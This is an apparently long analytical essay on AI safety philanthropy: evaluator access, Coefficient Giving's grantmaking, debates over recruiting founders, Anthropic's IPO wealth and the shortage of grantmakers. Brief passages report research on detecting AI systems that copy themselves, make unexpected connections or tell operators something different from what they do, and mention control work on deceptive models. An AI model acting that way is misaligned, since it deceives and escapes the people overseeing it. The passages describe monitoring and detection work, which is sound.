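People at METR have thought for some time that their work is limited mainly by what developers will share. Replying to questions about METR's role as an auditor, one of them described developers' willingness to share access and information as a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity or expertise. They thought this was especially true of tasks that take little staff time, such as placing one METR employee inside a company to observe how it works. Their view is useful to know because a developer can use a shortage of evaluators to excuse its own reluctance to share.

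Building and funding still matter for access. Anthropic would have had little reason to give six desks to a group with no staff or published methods, and METR had spent years developing both with donors' money. That record made METR an obvious choice when developers wanted to show they were open to scrutiny. A new evaluator also faces Steiner's reputation loop, but it must satisfy a developer as well as a funder, and the developer may prefer not to be examined.

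Laws could make access depend less on companies' goodwill. American states have begun to require some independent auditing of AI, and Congress is debating it, but Mother Jones reports that company policies still determine what groups like METR can see. A legal right to inspect would also change what donors can usefully fund. If the law required 20 assessments in the invented example, the evaluator's original $5 million would pay for only half of them, and money would become what limits the number of assessments.

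Outsiders can already do some monitoring without AI developers' permission. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigations and AI safety to examine how outsiders might detect AI systems acting beyond human control. It sets three priorities, all of which investigators could pursue without developers' help: collecting conversations in which users report worrying behaviour, watching public internet records for AI systems making unexpected connections or copying themselves, and comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does. One observatory has already used the first method to document hundreds of incidents.

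A shortage of money does seem to be limiting this work. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most useful structural change, and they think philanthropists could pay for a monitoring body immediately. Their methods are exploratory, and they admit that a loss of control can't be detected from open sources in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most informative records, such as companies' internal logs, are private. The researchers hope public evidence will help make the case for giving regulators access to those records.

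## Coefficient Giving and the search for founders

Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team. He wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025) that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. In December 2025 he listed gaps he hoped to fill, including tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour from outside the companies. He also wanted people to work on ways of verifying AI treaties, on computer security for AI companies, and on policy in countries the field had neglected. A group that wanted to do such outside monitoring would probably ask Coefficient Giving for money, and the funder would probably welcome the request.

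Coefficient Giving had probably contributed to this itself. In 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote on its website that staff expected to find most grants through their own searching and networking. They would fund very few uninvited proposals and might not reply to the rest, so someone with a plan for verifying treaties had little reason to spend a week writing a proposal.

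### A funder short of staff

Finding grants this way takes a lot of staff time, and in 2023 Cotra was making Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants almost alone. Peter Favaloro, who later built a team to work alongside her, admitted that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back for a year or two. He also said that when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

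The open call that Cotra had put off came in early 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits it with helping to raise the funder's giving to technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The funder could evidently find projects once someone had time to read proposals. But better AI models had also made safety experiments easier to run, so some of these projects may not have existed when Favaloro's colleagues were searching.

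By September 2026, a typical Coefficient Giving grant needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organization approved $10 million for him to start an institute. Staff time was still the main limit on its grantmaking, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same shortage across the field.

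### One funder's share of the money

Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, or about 72 per cent of the roughly $554 million given by all the funders on its list. This share is approximate because the list counts some money twice. Based on Manifund's mid-2026 forecasts, the share would fall to about 56 per cent that year because other funders are growing even faster.

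Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures can decline to fund them, so many applicants have to satisfy both. The couple have a stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest, Tuna told Forbes India.

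Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to act on the view that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime.

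Many of its top grantees also want less than half their money to come from any one donor. Suppose a group will accept from Good Ventures only as much as it raises elsewhere. If Good Ventures offers $10 million and other donors give $3 million, the group's budget in millions is

3 + min(10, 3) = 6

Another $1 million from a different donor would raise the group's budget to $8 million, but a larger offer from Good Ventures would not raise it at all. The group is short of money even though its main donor is willing to give it $7 million more.

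Groups that set no such limit can grow faster, but they may become more dependent. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double the funder's support over the previous four years. They also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave. Staff had encouraged both organisations to propose bigger plans. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Berger whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said it clearly would not.

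### What people avoid proposing or saying

Dependence on one donor can affect which organisations people try to start. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of AI policy advocacy on the political right. In late 2024 Habryka argued that this gave founders a strong reason not to work with conservatives. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed both points in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He said his team had searched for conservative groups for years and consistently found donors for work it considered good enough. He thought millions of dollars were available for strong proposals, but that there were too few of them.

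They may both be right, because founders choose a project before they talk to a grantmaker. A founder who hears that the largest donor avoids conservative advocacy may start something else, and Muehlhauser would then see only that nobody had applied. One commenter thought a donor this important to a field should be very open about what it won't support. People who care about the neglected work could then find other donors, or earn money to pay for it themselves.

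Researchers may also follow funders' tastes when they choose a subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpreting models' internal mechanisms "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But interpretability also had free tools and many questions a beginner could tackle, so it might have become popular anyway.

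In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast interview, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. After that, Habryka said, a project had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation to get funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. He also believed that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could cost a group its grant, so some criticism may go unspoken. The hosts warned that the interview was one-sided.

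Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. The examples show that Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't stop people attacking OpenAI or Anthropic, but criticising one's own donor is riskier. Transformer is a better counterexample to Habryka's claim, because it published an article on the field's closed circle of funders and researchers and disclosed in it that Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder. Moskovitz has also put money into Habryka's Lightcone Commons. We can't infer much from either case about a new graduate applying for a first grant, who has more to lose by being outspoken.

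### Bergal's case for recruiting

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team tries to influence people's careers. It has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on the team and once chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026 that many people joining groups such as Apollo, METR and Redwood could found or help to start a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way.

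Bergal starts with what she calls the multiplier argument. Someone could spend a little time on safety research, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. The friend's career would contribute far more than that bit of research, so recruiting the friend nearly doubles what the person achieves over a lifetime. She accepts that this depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easy it is to change people's plans.

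It also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher gives up a year to run a training programme, and five participants go on to work in AI safety for ten years each. If none of them would have entered the field without it, the programme has added 50 years of work. If all five would have entered six months later anyway, it has added two and a half years. If they are also a third as productive as the organiser, those two and a half years are worth less than the year the organiser gave up.

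The stories Bergal collected include both kinds of effect. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. He credits a student group, a careers call and a year of internships, among other things, with changing his mind. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that she took AI seriously perhaps six months sooner because she had friends at Oxford who worried about it. Bergal chose people she thought were doing valuable work, and she says the selection is partly cherry-picked.

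Her broader evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents were asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. University groups came first at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences at 12 per cent. Only 2 per cent named MATS, which was still new.

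Bergal points out several weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations it was evaluating, and people may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Suppose half the respondents came through funded programmes and 90 per cent of them named one. The other half would then need to name one only 30 per cent of the time to give the same overall result:

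0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The survey also left out most people who attended the same groups and then did something else, so it can't show how often a programme changes a career or what each recruit costs. A respondent could also list a student group as one of four influences while believing the other three would have been enough. The 60 per cent figure is decent evidence that these programmes reached many of the people now in the field, but much weaker evidence that those people would be working elsewhere without them.

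The funder designed the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and a good result supports the team's budget. Bergal's outside endorsements came from two leaders of Redwood, which Coefficient Giving also funds. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know how many of the people she had in mind were capable of founding anything, but thought those who were should strongly consider it. Bergal deserves credit for publishing her doubts about the data.

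Readers raised other doubts. One expected that perhaps half of those who entered the field in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal replied that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another reader pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown out of efforts to interest people in AI risk, so those efforts might have been harmful overall so far. Bergal thought that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with making the world aware of the danger. She believed that without the movement, powerful AI would have arrived only a little later and people would have been less prepared.

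A more practical suggestion was to insure founders, which might persuade people to leave safe jobs. If founders it had encouraged failed, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month until they found a decent job, for up to five years. Most would probably find one quickly. If ten founders failed and each needed four months at $4,000, the insurance would cost $160,000, less than many single grants.

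### Kidd and Habryka on founders

Ryan Kidd of MATS had already argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that the field gave founders too little respect. He wrote the post with ChatGPT, declared a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself, and admitted that many of his claims had less support than he would like.

Kidd wanted the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. That requires annual growth of between

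10^(1/8) ≈ 1.33 and 100^(1/8) ≈ 1.78,

or 33 to 78 per cent. At MATS, applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50 per cent a year and applications from trainees even faster, but the number of researchers actually at work was growing by only 25 per cent. At that rate the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd concluded that the main constraints were training programmes and people to found them.

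Kidd thought the field's culture discouraged founders. Those who worry most about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, while founders need to take risks and win over investors. Researchers get more status and often better pay, and grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed new organisations' growth for fear of lowering the field's quality. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had been growing two- or threefold each year. Kidd wanted career advisers to present founding an organisation as a proper career, and Open Philanthropy to issue calls for new organisations with examples of what it hoped to fund.

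Habryka also wanted more people to start organisations, but he thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He first asked whether the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were the most obvious examples of AI safety founders. If Kidd simply wanted a bigger field, those companies could absorb a great deal of talent, but Habryka expected the consequences to be quite bad.

Kidd believed that funders and programmes could keep their standards high even if recruitment brought in weaker people. Habryka answered that rejected people don't simply leave but come to feel entitled to the field's money and jobs, and that some work hard to look like what selectors want. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades. He also thought that growth mostly sent people to AI companies, where they did little to make AI safer and came under pressure to understate the danger.

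His third objection was that a charity has no market to correct it, so its founder needs an unusually good understanding of the problem. He expected that young people encouraged to found "something in AI safety" would end up selling AI companies training environments vaguely connected to safety. He preferred founders who had first shown their judgement by writing in public, or who had worked for a long time with someone who had.

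Kidd replied with a long list of organisations he considered successful, including Redwood, METR, Apollo and BlueDot. He knew of only two companies that had come out of AI safety and sold training environments, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka answered that such companies had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years.

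Kidd reported that MATS had accepted 33 per cent of applicants in the summer of 2022 but only 4.3 per cent in the summer of 2025. It had accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 and expected to accept 27 per cent of mentor applicants for its next programme. He said that mentors' ratings of trainees, scores on a coding test and job placements had all improved, and that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards.

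Habryka thought the typical participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, though he accepted that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he considered an improvement. Their disagreement was partly about what makes a good recruit.

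### What evidence would decide it

Kidd's acceptance rates are not conclusive, because a popular programme can become more selective and still choose worse people. Suppose 100 people apply for 33 places, 20 of them are very good, and the programme takes all 20. Three years later, 2,000 people apply for 86 places. Of these, 100 are very good, but another 400 have learned to look just as good on paper. If the programme picks all 86 from these 500 and can't tell them apart, about 17 will be very good. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33 to 4.3 per cent, and the share of very good participants from 61 to 20 per cent.

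Habryka acknowledged that mentors' ratings are more useful, but he suspected they had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly want coding skill. If the average rating a theorist gives fell from 8 to 7 while new mentors gave their trainees 9, the overall average could still rise. MATS could check this by comparing ratings from mentors who had taught several cohorts. It could also ask outside researchers to judge work from different years without telling them the year.

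Job placements are harder to interpret. Berger reports that over 80 per cent of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and that they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies. Kidd counts these jobs as a success, while Habryka sees many of them as part of the problem. Better employment statistics won't change either man's mind unless they also show what the staff achieved, such as findings that led a company to delay a model.

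Habryka thought the Chinese model Kimi K2 was basically as well aligned as Anthropic's models, which suggested to him that Anthropic's safety researchers had made little difference. But other developers can copy published safety methods, so the similarity could also mean that the research had spread. A fairer test would look for safety methods that Anthropic had not shared.

Habryka also proposed that, after five years, a small panel trusted by both sides judge how a group of newer organisations had turned out. This would be more informative than another exchange of examples, especially if the two men agreed in advance on what counted as success. The group should include organisations that had closed by then, since a list like Kidd's naturally consists of groups that people still remember.

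Everyone in this debate recommends something close to their own job. Kidd trains researchers and thinks the field needs more training programmes. Bergal funds capacity-building and thinks more people should do it. Habryka runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the field publishes, and prefers founders who publish their ideas. They may still be right, since people tend to choose work they believe in. But the people who agree with them often have a similar stake. Berger, for example, presents MATS as one of his organisation's best early bets and discloses that his wife now works there.

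### Recruiting founders

The history of MATS supports one part of Kidd's case. MATS was a side project of some students connected with Stanford when Open Philanthropy made its first grant of $250,000 to it in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. The fairly small grant came well before the organisation it helped to create, although Berger has chosen an unusually successful example.

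Muehlhauser calls the more deliberate version of this "active grantmaking". Staff decide what organisation ought to exist, look for a suitable founder and persuade them to take the money. The founder can then reshape the plan. Muehlhauser thinks the method has worked very well, but it takes much more staff time than renewing a grant or reading an application. In December 2025 he was therefore trying to hire recruiters to find founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. One person who replied had spent years filling gaps in the field with their own money, and had helped produce a map of its organisations and a list of its funders.

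In his letter, Berger explains that the extra work can be worthwhile because some of the funder's best grants, far above its usual standard, were possible only after staff recruited a founder. He warned that time spent on this work might keep AI giving from rising much in 2026, but it rose a great deal anyway. He also worried that a funder can come to believe it has all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. This danger is greater for Coefficient Giving than for a small donor, because a founder who disagrees with its plan has few comparable funders to turn to.

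### Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for an organisation that had launched the month before. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that this was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit. It was also more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in nine years.

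The organisation, Resolution, looks for principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in training and tests to behave well elsewhere. It wants AI systems to do much of the research. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads it. Other founders came from Timaeus and from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project.

In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders argued for creating one large organisation instead of several small ones, partly because they expected different lines of research to help one another. Timaeus's theory of learning might show when to intervene in a model's training, for example, while work on supervising very capable models might show what to aim for. If separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have only six chances to do so. A large organisation can also spread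 the cost of security over more projects, and AI companies may insist on good security before they share unreleased models. The founders also expected one large organisation to raise money more easily.

Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. This protects the funder if the organisation can't grow as fast as planned, while still letting the founders know what they can spend at the start. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. By early August, Resolution had an office and nearly 30 staff, and was still looking for someone to run its operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Resolution had aimed for 40 to 80 people within two years.

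Most of the organisation was built after it received funding. Nobody could have built a research group of this size, with so much computing, using savings and free evenings, the way Lin built Neuronpedia. But Irving had helped to develop one of the main methods for training models to follow human preferences, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus had given up a tenured mathematics post to apply his theory to AI safety. The funder could judge the founders on years of work elsewhere, much as Steiner had hoped when he asked people with reputations to start organisations, so the $160 million grant is little evidence of how a founder without such a record would fare.

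Resolution may also make it harder for other groups to start. Its founders accept that the field lacks experienced researchers to found new groups, and that Resolution will be recruiting the same people. They don't plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. They hope to compensate by sharing tools and making the case for smaller groups to funders. They will also spend a small part of the grant on outside research.

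They stayed outside the AI companies partly so they could speak freely if their research showed that alignment is very difficult. For now, Coefficient Giving is their only funder. This gives them no reason to soften criticism of an AI company, but they could lose all their funding if Coefficient Giving changes its mind. They plan to raise money from several sources once they have results.

### Project Tailwind

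In September 2026 Coefficient Giving issued the kind of call that Kidd had requested. Its *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious AI safety organisations and argues that "institutions need founders". The funder is also using talent scouts, paying for successful referrals and holding pitch days. Scott Alexander advertised the call on his widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, which should help it reach people outside the funder's usual circle.

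Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of three sizes. A founder with an idea can receive $200,000 to $2 million to develop it, test it and find colleagues over 9 to 18 months. A team ready to launch can receive $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months. Exceptional founders, or organisations with a strong record, can receive $20 million to $200 million or more. Founders can apply for the next size as soon as things are going well, even after three months.

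The smallest grants closely resemble the exploration grants that Hobbhahn proposed. Applicants don't need a registered organisation, and they can pay themselves a competitive salary. If they later decide a company would work better, the funder will consider supporting a public benefit corporation, though it expects this to take longer. These grants pay for much of the work that advocates of building first want researchers to do before asking for money.

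Coefficient Giving wants applicants to explain convincingly how their project would reduce catastrophic risk, and it is especially interested in people who have built complex systems, done deep research or run organisations. Someone without such a record can still apply but may not get a reply, because the funder doesn't expect to answer everyone. It also filters out proposals that its systems identify as written by AI. These practices save staff time, which is what it lacks most, but they make it easy to miss a good founder who writes a poor proposal.

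Project Tailwind has more ways of finding outsiders than the Future Fund's open call had. It encourages founders to start with a small grant and to spend some of it talking to people already working on the problem. Some may conclude they should join an existing group instead, and Coefficient Giving is willing to pay for a new team within one.

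## New wealth from AI companies and the field's ability to spend it

On 18 November 2026, two months after Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares, offering 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut.

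Hardly any of that $81 billion is available for charity. Anthropic sold almost all the shares itself and raised about $79.4 billion for the business. Existing shareholders sold the other 23.6 million shares for just under $2 billion. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock, or $1.8 billion in total. Charities care about the listing because the founders and staff own many more shares, which now have a public price and which they can start to sell or give away.

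### Paid, pledged and projected

The founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their stakes to philanthropy. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, so at the offer price the pledge is worth

0.8 × 1.69 billion × $83 ≈ $112 billion.

That is about 60 times what the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) points out that the company's filing calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. The filing also leaves the timing and the recipients open. If the founders gave away 80 per cent of the cash they planned to raise in the listing, charities would receive about $1.5 billion, a little over 1 per cent of the pledge.

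The founders have less reason than most to keep their shares. A special share gives the seven of them just over half the votes on most shareholder questions. A founder who keeps only 2 per cent of their original holding still helps decide how to cast those votes, so giving shares away need not reduce their influence. Past donors have nonetheless been slow to give. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to act more urgently because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

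Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are also newly rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares with its own. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reports that charitable giving cost enough to appear in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. However, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Sataua values at about $50 billion at the last private funding round's price. The fund may support non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it will reach safety research.

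OpenAI's wealth takes a different form because a charity already owns a large part of the company. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand and awarded $41 million in grants. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

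The OpenAI Foundation's grantmaking seems to be on schedule. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. But $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025, and the foundation divides that money between medicine, jobs, community groups and resilience, which includes model safety among other things.

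The largest annual figure is a projection that Alexander Berger gave the news site Semafor in September. He said AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as much as four or five Gates Foundations spend. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure of $37 billion in May, based on AI companies' valuations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that Berger's figure comes from a model and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. OpenAI has postponed its listing, which its chief executive said was to deal with safety concerns. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives 2027 as the earliest likely date.

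| Money | Sum | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grants in 2025 | $41 million | Awarded |
| OpenAI Foundation grants over the past eight months | $1 billion | Approved; several hundred million paid |
| OpenAI Foundation's plan for disease and AI resilience | $25 billion | Promised over an unspecified number of years |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Pledged, but revocable |
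| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $50 billion at the last private price | Planned |
| Extra American philanthropy from AI wealth | $37 billion to $40 billion a year | Projected |

All these sums cover more than AI safety. According to KSL, the US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic founder will give to a government savings scheme for children, and animal welfare and anti-poverty charities also hope for a share. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given the field less than $5 billion in total up to mid-2026, and that it could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right, or about 14 per cent of her projected total. That seems possible, given how many of the new donors work on AI, but it depends on Ransohoff's projection, which is also a guess.

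### Thirty to sixty people

Some causes can spend a large sum of new money more easily than others. GiveDirectly, an anti-poverty charity, sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones and offers a phone for about $15 to people who don't have one. It has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, and this year it raised investment to build a larger supply of phones. AI safety donors can't buy anything similar that would help them spend faster. They have to find people whose work is worth funding, and few people are trained to judge this.

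Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The total rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders and advisers. He had regularly seen apparently fundable proposals wait too long or fail outright because nobody had time to examine them.

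That spring, Coefficient Giving told job applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct more than $100 million. It said that when it hired one fewer person, that money usually went unspent for another year. Too few people applied, and it extended the deadline. It also closed a call for governance proposals, partly to give its staff more time to create new projects.

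The best evidence that spending is mainly limited by the number of grantmakers comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which tripled its staff in about a year and roughly tripled the money it gave. The team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If good projects had been running out, the new staff would have had to settle for weaker ones. But the team was judging its own recent grants, and research grants often take years to show results.

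Some rough arithmetic shows what a tenfold rise in money would do. Take 45 grantmakers, the middle of Hazell's range, and suppose each can properly investigate 40 grants a year. Together they can handle 1,800 grants. The $1.85 billion expected from the main funders in 2026 then comes to an average grant of

$1.85 billion / 1,800 ≈ $1 million.

With $18.5 billion and the same staff, the average grant would have to be about $10 million, which is more than a new graduate or most small teams can use. To keep the average at $1 million, the field would need 450 grantmakers. Reaching that number would take a little over three years if the number of grantmakers doubled every year, or about two if it tripled every year, as the technical team did. Coefficient Giving's figures for new staff imply a similar range, from about 185 people if each moves $100 million to about 620 if each moves $30 million.

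A tenfold rise is an extreme case because it would use nearly half of Berger's $40 billion, which is meant to cover every cause in the country. 80,000 Hours considers $5 billion a year possible, which is less than three times the 2026 figure. On the same assumptions, spending that much would require about 120 grantmakers, and the field could train that many within two years by doubling their number each year.

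Funders may still struggle to double. Coefficient Giving has hired several new graduates who soon moved large sums, but it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. One reader noted that all the graduates it cited had attended Harvard or Oxford. Another had stopped recommending such jobs to friends because organisations kept announcing a desperate shortage and then rejecting thousands of clever applicants. A shortage of experienced managers would explain both the appeals and the rejections, though rejected applicants could fairly object that the advertisements didn't mention it.

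New funders also recruit from old ones. In August the OpenAI Foundation's appeal *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. The foundation had already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants. Hazell left the same funder to work on grantmaking strategy at Astralis. These moves may put people where they can do more good, but they don't increase the number of experienced grantmakers.

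The shortage matters less for groups that every funder already knows. The critic who could name five organisations ready for another $10 million was thinking of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators for a month or two and moves millions of dollars to such groups. A team leader at Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can be short of money because it wants more of its income to come from other donors, because extra money would do too little good to meet the funder's standard, because it has expanded its plans since its last grant, or because it is waiting for a renewal. More grantmakers would shorten the wait for renewals and notice expanded plans sooner. But only other donors can make an organisation less dependent on Coefficient Giving, and they could start by adding to grants that its staff have already investigated.

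### Ways to spread the work

Donors who can't hire their own grantmaker can share one, as on Lightcone Commons. If an investigation takes 20 hours and ten donors are interested, sharing it saves 180 hours. Deciding in rounds also lets evaluators compare projects. But if rounds are quarterly, an applicant who misses the deadline by a day must wait three months to be considered.

Donors who share an evaluator also share its mistakes. Suppose any one evaluator overlooks a particular good project half the time. If five donors each use their own evaluator, and the evaluators judge independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the donors share one evaluator, the chance is 50 per cent. Real evaluators would often agree, because they would read the same papers and consult the same experts, so sharing one raises the risk by less than in this example. The increase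 is probably largest for unusual projects, on which evaluators would disagree.

Grantmaking.ai tries to get more people to judge grant proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised its first round, which offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and invited the public to contribute reviews. Donors can read these reviews for free, and people with relevant knowledge can correct mistakes before any money is paid out. However, public reviewers may hesitate to criticise people they expect to work with, and applicants can study old reviews to learn what reviewers like. The scheme also suits small sums best. It gave $1 million to 33 projects, or about $30,000 each, and at that size it would take 33,000 grants to spend $1 billion.

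Regranting can move more money per decision. A thousand regrantors with $1 million each could distribute $1 billion a year, but more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants after four months. If half of the new regrantors also made no grants, the field would need 2,000 of them to distribute the same amount. The field has only a few thousand people, so regrantors would often be judging friends, colleagues and former employers. Declaring these conflicts helps, but regrantors may still overrate people they know.

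Funders can spend the money with the least staff time by making grants as large as the $160 million for Resolution. Six or seven of them would use up $1 billion. If money grows much faster than the number of grantmakers, a lot of it will probably go to grants of this size. Large organisations can use the money, especially for computing, but like Resolution they compete with new groups for experienced staff.

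### Old networks and new donors

More money won't reach unfamiliar people if the same evaluators still choose who gets it. Most AI safety institutions are in a few cities, and their staff tend to know one another. People in Lagos, Nairobi and Jakarta are drafting rules for AI or teaching courses without pay, but the trusted contacts a grantmaker asks about applicants may never have heard of them. Hiring more evaluators from the same universities would speed up decisions without changing who gets approved.

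Critics want funders to send scouts to places the funders don't know, and to judge applicants by their work, such as a draft policy or a course, instead of their connections. This is a good suggestion, but following it takes much more time per dollar than renewing a grant in London or San Francisco. A funder short of staff will be tempted to put it off, especially when it has more money to give out.

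The new donors could have their own bias. People who made their fortunes at Anthropic may believe that companies can make powerful AI safe with enough technical research, and so may not want to support campaigners who think companies should stop building it. But Leicht's *The Flood* describes prospective donors with more varied views. Some want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, while others think that only public use will reveal the models' faults. Some favour nationalising the companies. The group includes Republicans and Democrats. His account isn't a survey, and outspoken people are probably easier to meet, but it suggests that donors disagree with one another more than the organisations they could fund do.

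Individual donors also have more legal freedom than Good Ventures, the field's largest source of money. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't fund political campaigns and has little room to support lobbying. An employee with shares to sell can do both. These donors will lose their main advantage if they only copy the big funders.

### Laws and elections

Advocates of political spending argue that research achieves little unless the law makes developers use it. A safety team could invent a reliable way to catch a deceptive model, and a company in a hurry could still release its next model without using the method. This is a serious objection to spending nearly everything on research. But legislators need something specific to require, so political spending would do more good if better tests existed.

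Politics can also absorb far more money. Film studios, advertising agencies and election campaigns already know how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so donors don't have to wait for anyone to train more grantmakers. Leicht worries that spending so much so quickly will turn politicians against the cause.

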